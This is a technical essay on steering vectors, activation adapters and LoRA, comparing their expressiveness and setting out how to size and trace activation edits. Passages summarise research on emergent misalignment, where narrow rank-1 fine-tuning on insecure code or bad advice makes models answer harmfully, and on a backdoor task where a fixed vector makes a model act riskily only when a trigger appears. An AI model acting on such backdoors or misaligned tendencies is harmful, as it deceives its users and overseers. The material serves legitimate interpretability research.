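*Why Steering Works* (2026) correctly groups steering vectors with weight updates because both change the activations. This shared property does not determine which weight updates an activation edit can reproduce.

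### A change of activations and a change of weights

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked this out for the gated MLP. Let $x$ be the MLP's input, and write $g = W_g x$ and $p = W_u x$ for the outputs of the gate-projection and the up-projection. A small change $\Delta x$ to the input changes the MLP's output by about

$$W_d\Big[\phi'(g) \odot p \odot (W_g \Delta x) + \phi(g) \odot (W_u \Delta x)\Big]$$

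The first term is the effect through the gate, and the second is the effect through the up-projection. Small changes to the three weight matrices instead change the output by about

$$(\Delta W_d)\,u + W_d\Big[\phi'(g) \odot p \odot (\Delta W_g\, x) + \phi(g) \odot (\Delta W_u\, x)\Big]$$

Both formulas leave out products of small changes. In the small example, the input is $(0.2, 1.4)$ and $u = 0.28$. Adding 0.1 to both entries raises $u$ to 0.45, while the first-order formula gives $0.28 + 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.44$.

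The two brackets have the same form, but only the weight update has the term $(\Delta W_d)\,u$, which sends the existing hidden activations in a new direction. In the small example, the down-projection writes only to the second entry of the stream, so no change to the MLP's input can move the first entry, but changing the down-projection by $(6, 0)$ does. Adila and colleagues conclude that an edit after the MLP can account for fine-tuning updates that an edit before the MLP cannot.

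This conclusion seems too strong in one respect and too weak in another. They write that the two changes differ only by the extra term. But for the brackets to match, a single $\Delta x$ must satisfy both $W_g \Delta x = \Delta W_g\, x$ and $W_u \Delta x = \Delta W_u\, x$. With the widths in the table above, that is 16,000 equations in 2,000 unknowns, so the brackets generally differ too.

However, the rest of the model depends only on the MLP's output, which has 2,000 entries, and a real down-projection, unlike the one in the toy example, can usually write in every direction of the stream. Some $\Delta x$ will therefore often produce the right output to first order, including the extra term. It would differ from input to input, and it might have to be so large that the first-order formula no longer applies. The expansion shows only that an edit after the MLP reaches the same result more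 simply.

### The argument for the post-block stream

Adila and colleagues go on to compare two points after the MLP: its output, and the post-block stream. Their target is the difference between the stream of a fully fine-tuned model and the stream of the original:

$$\delta = h_{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_{\text{original}}$$

Adding this difference would reproduce the fine-tuned model's stream exactly. In a Llama model, they found that the MLP output was 40% to 70% of the size of the block's output, depending on the layer. From this they argue that editing the MLP output misses whatever fine-tuning changes through attention and the skip connection, so the edit should be made in the post-block stream.

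The argument fails for a constant vector, at least in a plain pre-norm block, because adding the vector at either point gives the same model. According to the paper's own appendix, the two points are identical for a freely chosen $\delta$. The 40% to 70% figure compares the MLP's normal output with the whole residual stream, and it does not limit what an edit at the MLP output can add.

The two points do differ for adapters, because they supply different inputs. An adapter at the MLP output computes its vector from $m_\ell$ alone, while one on the post-block stream uses $y_\ell + m_\ell$, which includes what attention and earlier layers wrote. Adila and colleagues give the extreme case of a zero down-projection, where the MLP output would be zero on every input and an adapter placed there could add only a constant.

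The post-block adapter also loses information, because it receives only the sum of the mid-block stream and the MLP output. Suppose one token has a mid-block stream of $(1, 7)$ and an MLP output of $(0, 1.4)$, and another has $(1, 8.4)$ and $(0, 0)$. Both sums are $(1, 8.4)$, so a post-block adapter has to add the same vector to both. An adapter at the MLP output receives a different input for each token, so it can add different vectors. Neither insertion point is strictly more expressive than the other.

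Adila and colleagues derive a formula for how much is lost. Let the columns of $H$ be the post-block streams of many examples and the columns of $M$ their MLP outputs, and let $A_p$ be a linear adapter on the MLP output. The best linear post-block imitation has a relative squared error of

$$\min_{A} \frac{\|AH - A_p M\|^2}{\|A_p M\|^2} = \sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}\,\sin^2\theta_i$$

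Each $\sigma_i$ is the strength of one pattern in how $A_p M$ varies across the examples, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between that pattern and the nearest one that a linear function of $H$ can produce. The error is zero if linear functions of $H$ can produce every pattern. They expect the error to be small as long as the MLP keeps similar examples close together, so they recommend the post-block stream.

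A post-block adapter differs from a weight update for the same reason. Changing the down-projection reweights the hidden activations and leaves $y_\ell$ unchanged, while a linear post-block adapter multiplies $y_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ by the same matrix. Adila and colleagues therefore trained an adapter and a weight update together, and forced them to write in perpendicular directions because they otherwise learned much the same change. The combination was best or tied for best in five of nine pairings of model and benchmark, but averaged over all nine, a rank-16 LoRA alone scored 61.8 against the combination's 61.4, with slightly more trained parameters.

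### How the forms compare with full fine-tuning

Their main experiment put a linear rank-8 adapter after every block and compared it with LoRA, ReFT and full fine-tuning. The six benchmarks cover yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), commonsense and science (WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge), mathematics (GSM8K and AQuA) and long nested list operations (ListOps). They chose the learning rate on validation data and averaged the results of five runs. They say LoRA performs worse at lower ranks, so they used rank 8 for it too, although it then had about ten times as many trained parameters as the adapter. The table gives the average gap to full fine-tuning, in percentage points.

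| Method | Parameters trained | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-block adapter, rank 8 | 0.04% | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.41–0.45% | −2.2 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| ReFT, rank 8 | 0.04% | −6.5 | −10.9 | −4.7 |
| Post-block adapter, rank 1 | 0.005% | −2.8 | −1.5 | −2.4 |
| One fixed vector per layer | 0.003% | −2.6 | −4.7 | −3.4 |

This is a strong result for so few parameters, but the paper's claim that its method consistently outperforms LoRA doesn't hold. On Qwen3-4B, LoRA scored higher on all six benchmarks. On Gemma, LoRA's whole deficit comes from ListOps, where it fell 12.2 points short. On the other five benchmarks, LoRA averaged about 0.4 points above full fine-tuning, and the post-block adapter averaged about 0.7 below it.

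ReFT's much larger deficit is more puzzling. The location of the edit can't explain it, because ReFT also edits the residual stream, and in this test it did so at every layer with the same number of parameters. The new adapter drops ReFT's requirement that the rows of its matrix be orthonormal, and details of that kind may matter more than the theory suggests.

Adila and colleagues acknowledge that whenever they intervened after the block, they did so at every layer, so their gains don't show which of the two choices helped. Their main results also leave out the most direct test of their argument, which is to move the same adapter to the MLP output.

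The bottom two rows of the table are the most informative about fixed vectors. In Llama and Qwen, training one vector per layer is the same as training a bias on every down-projection, which makes it a part of BitFit. A rank-1 adapter also writes in a single direction per layer but lets the amount vary with the input. This variation added 3.2 points on Gemma, 1.0 on Qwen and nothing on Llama-3.2-1B. In all three models, the fixed vectors came within five points of full fine-tuning on average, so input dependence accounts for a modest part of what training achieves on these tasks.

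On WinoGrande, linear and nonlinear adapters performed about equally in Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

Two further tests used less structured training. One was instruction tuning, for which Adila and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 52,000 examples and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, correcting for length. Full fine-tuning won 11.49% of comparisons, the nonlinear adapter 11.34% and the better of two LoRAs 10.52%. Each figure has a standard error of about half a point, so the results hardly separate the methods.

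The reinforcement-learning test showed a clearer difference. After training on GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model answered 84.7% of problems correctly with the nonlinear adapter and 81.5% with LoRA, with errors below one point. The test covered only one model and one benchmark. Before this training, the model scored 10.2%, which is suspiciously low for a reasoning model, so much of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format.

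### When a LoRA acts like a fixed vector

A LoRA's output can vary with every token, but it does not have to. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked at what such an adapter had learned. Out-of-context reasoning is the ability of a fine-tuned model to use facts that its training data only implied. For example, a model trained on distances between "City 12345" and known cities may be able to name the hidden city. In another version, the model is trained to pick risky options and then asked whether it is risk-seeking.

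Researchers put a rank-64 LoRA on the down-projection of one layer in Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vector it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value. The adapter therefore used roughly one direction out of the 64 available, even on the unrelated passage.

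This alone doesn't make the adapter a fixed vector, because absolute cosine ignores whether the vectors differ in length or point in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the LoRA with a constant vector extracted from its outputs. On a task about hidden numerical functions, the constant vector matched the LoRA in early layers, but its results varied more and it generalised less well. Vectors they trained from scratch matched or beat the LoRA on every task except one with a backdoor.

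The added vector was constant, but its effect depended on the input in two ways. In the tasks with hidden cities and functions, the researchers added it only at the tokens of the codename, which supplied some of the input dependence that an adapter would otherwise provide. They also added it before Gemma 3's extra normalisation of the MLP output, so its effect on the residual stream varied with that output. If such a vector is much longer than the MLP's output, the normalised result points in almost the same direction every time, and the MLP's contribution nearly vanishes.

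The backdoor task shows most clearly why a fixed vector can do more than the ordering of forms suggests. The model had to choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise. With a fixed vector at the last token, it did this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, even though the vector contained no information about the trigger.

The vector probably changes the last token's queries so that they match the trigger's keys, and attention then brings the trigger's information across only when the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues restored the original model's queries at the last token in every layer, and the effect disappeared, which supports this explanation. A constant edit can therefore produce conditional behaviour, because the rest of the model responds to it differently depending on the input. Neither the vector nor the LoRA taught the model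 to report that it had a backdoor, so this task can't show whether the LoRA's extra flexibility would have helped with that.

Retraining with a different random seed gave vectors that pointed in quite different directions. They also were not much like the obvious candidate, the activations for the real city or function minus those for its codename. Several vectors evidently have the same effect, so a vector that works is weak evidence that the model represents the concept along that direction.

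### How much one direction can do

Rank-1 adapters have become a test case in research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful data starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that a single rank-1 LoRA was enough to cause it. Such an adapter on a down-projection adds only multiples of one vector to its layer's output.

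*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the behaviour in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a rank-1 adapter trained on risky financial advice. The adapter had a scaling factor of 256, so the vector it added could be long even though its rank limited it to one direction.

Other parts of the original account held up less well. Rao and colleagues didn't find that the onset of misalignment coincided with a sudden turn in the adapter's direction during training. Forty examples of good advice seemed to correct the model's misalignment and protect it from a second round of bad advice, but this depended on the good answers being longer than the bad ones. When the answers were the same length, the model could become misaligned again.

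A low-rank adapter can cause a broader change than a high-rank one, as Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found in one setting in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security flaws, with LoRA on all its linear layers, and then asked it questions unrelated to code. At rank 1, 10.4% of all responses were misaligned. The rate fell to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, and was near zero with full fine-tuning.

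They think a low-rank update has too little room to build a dedicated skill for writing insecure code, so training instead uses a general direction for misbehaviour that the model already contains. The activations are consistent with this, since their change at rank 1 pointed partly along such a direction, with a cosine of 0.17. The cosine fell as rank increased and was −0.10 under full fine-tuning.

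The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models of the same family, the rate stayed at 2% or below at every rank. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, full fine-tuning made about 22% of responses misaligned. The training data seem to matter at least as much as the form of the update. Still, a small edit won't necessarily have small side effects.

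Rank-1 updates can also produce a more benign change, such as better reasoning. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) put a rank-1 LoRA on all seven weight matrices of every layer in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and trained it on 1,000 worked solutions from a reasoning model. It recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning on three benchmarks. On one of these, a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 58.1%, compared with 59.1% for full fine-tuning.

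These adapters seem to do more than add a fixed vector. Each one computes a single number per token, and for many adapters that number was high only on particular kinds of text, such as mathematical symbols or the word "Wait". When Ward and colleagues tried to steer the model with the extracted directions alone, they needed more than 50 times the normal activation size for a noticeable effect, and the results were inconclusive. The gate-projection adapters had the strongest average effect, and they act before the nonlinearity, where a change has no fixed direction in the residual stream. For this task, how much each adapter adds at each token and where it acts seem to matter as much as its direction.

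### Which form to use

A fixed vector is a good first choice when the desired change is similar on every input, such as a change in tone or in general willingness to refuse. It needs no training if a difference of means works, and researchers can scale it, reverse it or store it as a bias. Its effects are also easier to trace because the same vector is added on every prompt, so any variation comes from how the model responds to it.

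Fixed vectors seem to do particularly well when training draws out something the model can already do. In mathematics, *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that vectors trained by reinforcement learning came close to full fine-tuning for nearly all the models it tested, and LoRA usually closed the remaining gap. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) studied image and video generators. It found that a LoRA with as many parameters as the vectors had no detectable advantage in reproducing the gains of reinforcement learning, but did better when supervised training had to teach the model the appearance of particular people.

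A bottleneck adapter suits cases where the change has to depend on the input and the budget is small. The post-block stream is a reasonable default location, because there the adapter can read everything the block and earlier layers have written. The adapter has to remain in the model as an extra computation, because the skip connection carries the stream unchanged past the block's weights, so no matrix in the block could absorb an adapter that acts on the whole stream.

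LoRA is the better choice when the edit has to change how attention or the MLP computes, or when the model has to learn something new. It merges into the weights, so it adds no computation at inference. However, when LoRA is applied to seven matrices in every layer, the adapters act together, and it's hard to attribute the result to any one of them. A LoRA on one down-projection avoids most of that problem. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it generalised at least as well as a LoRA on every layer, except on the backdoor task.

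You can also start with the more flexible form and test whether the task uses that flexibility. For example, you can train a LoRA on one down-projection, then record the vectors it adds on both relevant and unrelated prompts. If they agree in direction, sign and length, you can replace the LoRA with the mean vector and measure the behaviour again. Any loss in performance is a direct estimate of how much input dependence contributed.

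## Setting the size of the change

A vector that transforms a model's output when added at layer 5 can do almost nothing at layer 30. This is partly because layers represent things differently, but much of the difference comes from the relative size of the change, which is the vector's length divided by the stream's. Normalisation makes a sublayer's response depend on this ratio. The stream usually gets longer with depth, so a vector of fixed length has a smaller relative size in later layers.

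### What normalisation does to an added vector

Write $|h|$ for the length of the stream. The root mean square of its $d$ entries is $|h|/\sqrt{d}$, so with the learned scales set to one, RMS normalisation gives $N(h) = \sqrt{d}\,h/|h|$. Adding a small vector $v$ changes the length of the stream by about $h \cdot v/|h|$, and therefore

$$\frac{1}{|h+v|} \approx \frac{1}{|h|}\left(1 - \frac{h \cdot v}{|h|^2}\right)$$

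Multiplying by $\sqrt{d}\,(h+v)$, leaving out products of small terms and subtracting $N(h)$ gives

$$N(h+v) - N(h) \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}}{|h|}\left(I - \frac{hh^\top}{|h|^2}\right)v$$

The factor in front shrinks as the stream's norm grows. The matrix in brackets removes the part of $v$ that points along $h$, because that part only rescales the stream.

A stream with 4,096 entries has a normalised copy of length 64. If the stream has length 10 and we add a vector of length 5 at right angles to it, the formula gives a change of 32, which is half the length of the next sublayer's input. If the stream has length 300, the same vector gives a change of about 1.07, or less than 2% of the input. The vector turns the first stream by 27 degrees and the second by one degree. If it pointed exactly along the stream, it would have no effect on the next sublayer's input in either case.

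The part along $h$ does have a delayed effect. It stays in the stream and increases its norm, so later sublayers' additions change the stream's direction less.

The formula is accurate only for small changes. In the earlier two-entry example, adding $(6, 0)$, which is 85% as long as the stream vector $(1, 7)$, changes the normalised stream by $(0.8, -0.4)$, while the formula predicts about $(1.18, -0.17)$. Adding $(0.6, 0)$ instead changes it by $(0.115, -0.021)$, close to the predicted $(0.118, -0.017)$.

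The learned scales also matter, and *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that they vary systematically with depth in 16 language models. A scale common to all entries multiplies both the ordinary input and the change, so their ratio stays the same. Scales that differ between entries can strengthen or weaken a particular direction, so two layers can respond differently to vectors of equal relative size.

The same arithmetic applies to the model's own updates. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that a late layer may write a nonzero vector that barely changes the residual stream's direction, and proposes an architecture in which a layer's contribution doesn't depend on the stream's norm. The sizing rules below assume an ordinary pre-norm model.

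### How the stream grows with depth

*Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) reports that in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the stream's norm grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total. At that rate, a vector added at layer 5 with half the stream's norm has about a tenth of the stream's norm at layer 41, unless later layers write more in its direction.

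They suspected that normalisation encourages this growth. To erase old information, a layer has to add its exact negative, which is hard because the layer receives only a normalised copy, from which the original length is hard to recover. Adding new information at greater length is easier, and makes the old information relatively small. This was only a guess about why the stream grows, but they had better evidence about how. The attention weights grew at about the same rate as the attention outputs, and from layer 30 to 43 the MLPs produced steadily longer outputs even from random inputs of fixed size. Much of the growth therefore seems to be built into the weights.

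The stream's growth rate differs a lot between models. In some models in the 2023 comparison, the stream shrank over part of the depth. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reported total growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed. The measured growth per layer was 11%, 8% and 33%, respectively. The Qwen3 rate can't hold throughout the model, because 33% growth at each of its 36 layers would lengthen the stream more than 20,000 times. Measuring the stream at the intended layer is safer than extrapolating from a published rate.

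Ignoring this growth can spoil a comparison between layers. In Qwen3-8B, MLP outputs have lengths of roughly 5 to 15 in early layers and 100 to 700 in late ones. Steering vectors with a fixed length of 10 made the model's text incoherent when added at early layers and had misleadingly weak effects at late ones. Setting each vector's length to 0.35 times the stream's length gave more consistent and coherent results. However, that test used only two prompts, and some vectors at very early layers still produced nonsense. A vector of that relative size turns the stream by at most about 20 degrees.

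A difference-of-means vector avoids some of this problem if it keeps its natural length. It comes from activations at the layer where it will be added, so it tends to be longer where the residual stream is longer. A multiplier of 1 moves an activation by the distance between the two groups' averages. Rescaling every vector to length one discards this information.

### Equal size does not mean equal effect

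Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, used relative size to compare different directions fairly. They connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, and wanted the model to report a cat in a picture of a dog. At the image tokens that covered the dog, they added a vector 0.2 times as long as the average stream vector at those tokens. To choose the direction, they computed how the final score for "cat" responds to small changes at the layer where they added the vector, and averaged the result over 23 images.

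The test covered 12 images, each edited separately at two layers, for 24 cases in total. The logit for "cat" overtook the one for "dog" in 22 to 24 of them, and the written answers changed coherently. The model still gave the dog's correct colour in 11 of 12 cases, so the edit had not simply scrambled the picture. Edits of the same relative size using a random direction, the row for "cat" in the unembedding matrix, or a difference of means each flipped at most one case in 24.

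On three smaller Qwen3 systems, the same method flipped at most one case in 12, whatever the strength. Lee and colleagues caution that these systems differ from GLM-5.2 in more than model size. A relative size of change that works in one model is therefore only a starting point for a search in another. If a vector fails at a reasonable size, its direction may be wrong.

### When the vector dominates

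As the added vector gets longer, the prompt's contribution makes up a smaller share of the stream. Suppose two prompts produce perpendicular streams of equal length, and we add the same vector to both, perpendicular to each. The table shows how far the vector turns each stream and how similar the two edited streams become, where a cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction.

| Relative size | Angle turned | Cosine between the two edited streams |
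|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 0.01 |
| 0.35 | 19° | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.20 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.50 |
| 10 | 84° | 0.99 |

When the added vector has a relative size of 10, the next sublayer receives almost the same input for both prompts. If the vector is present at every token, attention can't restore the difference between the prompts, because the values it averages are nearly identical too. Later layers can't outgrow the vector either, because normalising their inputs bounds the size of their outputs.

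Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved what happens in the limit. Let $W$ be the unembedding matrix. As the strength $\alpha$ goes to plus or minus infinity, the logits approach

$$W\,N(\pm v)$$

This expression no longer includes the prompt or any of the layers between the edit and the output, so the model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the input. Those probabilities depend only on which tokens' unembedding rows align with the vector.

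### Behaviour and text quality as the strength rises

To find out what happens before that limit, Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a much simpler model. It gives each context its own freely trained vector and maps that vector to logits with one matrix, so it has no later layers and no normalisation. They assume that it has learned the training probabilities perfectly, and that each concept corresponds to its own set of tokens. For a difference-of-means vector, the probability of token $z$ at strength $\alpha$ is then

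$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Here $p_0$ is the original probability, and $M(z)$ is the average log-probability of token $z$ in contexts that express the concept, minus its average in the contrasting contexts. As $\alpha$ increases, a token becomes more likely as long as its $M$ is above the current probability-weighted average over all tokens. That average rises with $\alpha$, so most tokens eventually fall below it and become less likely.

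For example, let the tokens "ecstatic", "happy" and "tired" have $M$ values of 2, 1 and −1, and steer towards joy:

| Strength $\alpha$ | ecstatic | happy | tired | Joy in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 42% | 46% | 12% | 88% |
| 2 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 99% |
| 3 | 87% | 13% | 0% | 100% |

As the strength increases, the total for joy climbs along an S-shaped curve and levels off, while the token "happy" rises and then falls. Between strengths of 2 and 3, the total barely rises and the output becomes less varied. The strength at which each token peaks also depends on the context, so the best strength varies from prompt to prompt.

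Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derived the cost on ordinary text. The loss (the penalty for assigning low probability to the actual next token) rises with the square of the strength near zero:

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{Var}(M)}$$

The last factor is the variance of $M$ over the model's possible next tokens, averaged across contexts. There is no linear term in $\alpha$, so a small edit increases the prediction loss very little, and doubling the edit quadruples the increase. The paper concludes that steering necessarily degrades global performance. This is nearly true by definition in its setting, because a model that already matches the data perfectly can only get worse at predicting it. Steering a model to be more polite also makes it worse at predicting rude text, but few people would call that damage.

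They tested these predictions on eleven language models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, mathematics and sycophancy. At each steering strength, they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts and had another model judge whether the concept was present. To measure how much steering degraded the models' general performance, they computed the loss on a million tokens of web text.

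Editing a middle layer gave results that mostly agreed with the theory. The concept became more frequent along a roughly S-shaped curve, and individual tokens rose and fell. The loss was U-shaped around zero and flattened at large strengths, as expected once the output no longer depends on the prompt. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell as the strength rose.

Edits to early layers had more erratic effects. The tokens that came to dominate were less related to the concept, and the concept's frequency followed the S-shaped curve less reliably. This is not surprising, because the simple model has nothing between the edit and the output, whereas many layers respond to an early edit. The S-shaped curve is therefore a hypothesis that needs to be checked for early-layer interventions.

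Measuring the concept also requires care. The judge was instructed to accept any related word, even in a nonsensical sentence, so gibberish could score near 100%. It also labelled words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, which produced a false early peak in one model. Giving the judge examples of what not to count removed most of that peak.

### A procedure for choosing the size

The first step is to run the unedited model on prompts like those it will handle, and record the length of the residual stream at the exact point and tokens where the vector will enter. A modest number of prompts is usually enough, since *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that lengths varied little across inputs in seven models.

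When a change is scaled to the average stream length, it is better to leave the first token out of that average unless the edit includes it. The first token's stream can be far longer than the others, and *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) found that such spikes shifted its measurements considerably, especially in Gemma-3-12B. If one token's stream has length 10,000 and 99 others have length 100, the average is 199, so a change meant to be 0.1 times the stream length is about 0.2 times the length for those 99 tokens.

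A few entries can account for most of the stream's length, so it also helps to check for them. These "massive activations" stay roughly constant across inputs, so they carry little information about the prompt. If one entry is 100 and all the others together have length 20, the stream's length is about 102. A vector of length 20 added to those other entries then has a relative size of only about 0.2, but it is as long as the part of the stream it changes. In such a model, it makes sense to start the search at a smaller relative size.

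The next step is to scale the vector to length one and multiply it by the chosen relative size and the average length of the residual stream vectors. A reasonable first sweep covers relative sizes of 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.35, 0.5 and 1, with both signs. If the edit enters at several layers, the total size matters, because each addition stays in the stream. A relative size of 0.2 at every token is also a much larger intervention than the same size at only the last token.

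Testing both signs is essential for vectors derived from the Jacobian, because the calculation does not determine their sign and the interesting behaviour may appear with only one. It is also useful for other vectors. At small sizes, reversing the sign should reverse the intended effect, while the loss on ordinary text should rise by a similar amount in both directions. If both signs change the behaviour in the same way, the cause is probably general disruption.

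Each size needs separate measurements of the target behaviour and the quality of the text. The difference between two logits, such as those of "Yes" and "No", is a sensitive measure of behaviour, and samples of full answers show whether the shift also appears in generated text. The checks on quality are the loss on unrelated text, accuracy on an ordinary benchmark, and a reading of some of the answers. A random vector of the same relative size serves as a control.

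Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the strength in two steps. The first is to find the largest strength at which the output still depends on the prompt and hasn't collapsed onto a few tokens. The second is to find the strength below this that gives the most of the target behaviour while keeping the loss within a fixed limit. That limit has to be judged for the application and can't be derived from the theory. If two strengths work about equally well, the smaller one is the better choice. The chosen strength should be checked on new prompts before anyone relies on it.

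### Calibrating the size without a target behaviour

Sometimes there is no behaviour to measure yet, as in a search for unknown steering vectors, which also needs an intermediate size. One calibration rule then uses the point at which the model stops responding in proportion to the change. Draw a set of random directions $v_i$ of length one at the source layer. For each, use the Jacobian to compute $u_i$, the change at the target layer per unit of length. Then add $Rv_i$ to the stream, measure the actual change $\Delta(Rv_i)$, and find the length $R$ at which

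$$\sum_i \left|\Delta(Rv_i) - Ru_i\right|^2 = \lambda$$

If $R$ is very small, the Jacobian predicts the response almost perfectly and the sum is close to zero. If $R$ is very large, complicated effects overwhelm the useful part of the response. For several models of about 7 billion parameters, $\lambda = 0.5$ worked when the target layer was ten layers after the source.

As written, the sum depends on the number of directions and on the scale of the model's activations. Dividing it by $\sum_i |Ru_i|^2$ gives a proportion, which is easier to carry over to another model but needs its own threshold. The rule also assumes that the response stops being proportional at about the same length for random directions as for important ones. This is convenient but not well established, so the result is best treated as the centre of a sweep.

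### Signs that the size is wrong

When the vector is too small, the logits shift slightly and the generated text stays the same or differs by a few words. Sampling can hide a real effect at this stage. A token whose probability rises from 0.01% to 0.5% is fifty times as likely, but 32 single-token samples still have an 85% chance of missing it. If the logits move steadily with the size of the vector, that is a reason to try a larger one. A larger vector could still make them jump even if they have hardly moved so far, because the activation may be in a stable region, where moving it has little effect until it crosses the edge.

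When the vector is too large, answers to unrelated prompts begin to resemble one another. The text may repeat a few words connected with the concept, or break down into punctuation. The loss is high and barely changes as the vector gets longer, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test approaches chance. Comparing the model's next-token probabilities with the softmax of $W\,N(v)$, where $N$ is the final normalisation with its learned scales, tests for this directly. If the two nearly match on several unrelated prompts, the vector is determining the output almost regardless of the prompt.

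## Predicting how an early change spreads to later layers and tokens

Suppose someone adds a vector $v$ to the third token's stream after block 10 of a 36-block model, in a prompt of 100 tokens. Unless later blocks cancel the vector, all 52 later attention and MLP sublayers get a different input at that token. Attention in block 11 can also carry the change to the 97 tokens that follow, which changes the inputs to their later sublayers too. So $98 \times 52 = 5{,}096$ sublayer outputs can differ from the unedited run. If the vector is added after block 35 instead, only 196 outputs can differ.

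This is the main reason a change at one early layer can alter so many later activations. The resulting differences may still be tiny or cancel out. If the early change is small, a linear approximation gives the combined size and direction of these differences.

### A linear approximation

Start with a single token and ignore the others. Let $\delta_{\ell-1}$ be a small change in its stream as it enters block $\ell$. The skip connection carries this change through the block, and the block adds a response of its own. For a small enough change, the response is a matrix $A_\ell$ times the change, so

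$$\delta_\ell \approx \delta_{\ell-1} + A_\ell\,\delta_{\ell-1} = (I + A_\ell)\,\delta_{\ell-1}$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ is the Jacobian of what block $\ell$ adds to the stream. Each entry gives the rate at which one component of that addition changes with one component of the block's input. If $T$ and $M$ are the corresponding Jacobians for attention and the MLP, then $I + A_\ell = (I + M)(I + T)$, so $A_\ell = T + M + MT$. The term $MT$ is the MLP's response to the change in attention's output. Both $T$ and $M$ include the normalising step, so they tend to shrink as the norm of the stream vector grows.

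Applying the formula to one block after another gives the change at target layer $t$ when $v$ enters after block $s$:

$$\delta_t \approx (I + A_t)(I + A_{t-1})\cdots(I + A_{s+1})\,v$$

The product of the brackets is the Jacobian from the source layer to the target layer. Its matrices depend on the activations of the unedited run, so the same vector can spread differently on two prompts. Multiplying out the brackets for three blocks gives eight terms:

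$$I + A_1 + A_2 + A_3 + A_2A_1 + A_3A_1 + A_3A_2 + A_3A_2A_1$$

Each term is a route from source to target. The blocks in that term respond to the change in order, and the skip connection carries the change past the other blocks.

### Three blocks in two dimensions

A stream with two entries is enough to show how the routes combine. Take three blocks with

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

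Block 1 adds half of the change in the first entry to the second entry. Block 2 doubles the change in the second entry. Block 3 subtracts the change in the second entry from the first. If $v = (1, 0)$ enters before block 1, the change becomes $(1, 0.5)$ after block 1, $(1, 1)$ after block 2 and $(0, 1)$ after block 3. The routes add up to the same result:

| Blocks that respond | Contribution |
|---|---|
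| None | $(1, 0)$ |
| 1 | $(0, 0.5)$ |
| 1 and 2 | $(0, 0.5)$ |
| 1 and 3 | $(-0.5, 0)$ |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $(-0.5, 0)$ |
| 2 alone, 3 alone, or 2 and 3 | $(0, 0)$ |
| Total | $(0, 1)$ |

The final change has the same length as $v$ but is perpendicular to it. If the output depended only on the first entry, $v$ would have a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0. If the output depended only on the second entry, the whole effect would come from the blocks' responses.

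If we add the same vector after block 1, $(1, 0)$ reaches the end unchanged because blocks 2 and 3 respond only to the second entry. Adding it one block earlier gave a different result because block 1 responds to the first entry. If block 1 had ignored $v$, the two results would have been the same.

### What the number of routes shows

With $n$ blocks between source and target, the product has $2^n$ terms, one for each route, and $\binom{n}{k}$ of these routes pass through exactly $k$ blocks. For 25 blocks there are 33,554,432 routes. One is the direct route, 25 pass through a single block, and 300 pass through two. The two largest groups are the routes through 12 blocks and the routes through 13, with 5,200,300 each. Moving the source one block earlier doubles the total.

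An early source therefore has many more routes to the output than a late one. The number of routes depends partly on what we count as a step, so having more of them doesn't necessarily mean having a larger effect. If each attention and MLP sublayer counts as a separate step, the same 25 blocks have $2^{50}$ routes, or about $10^{15}$.

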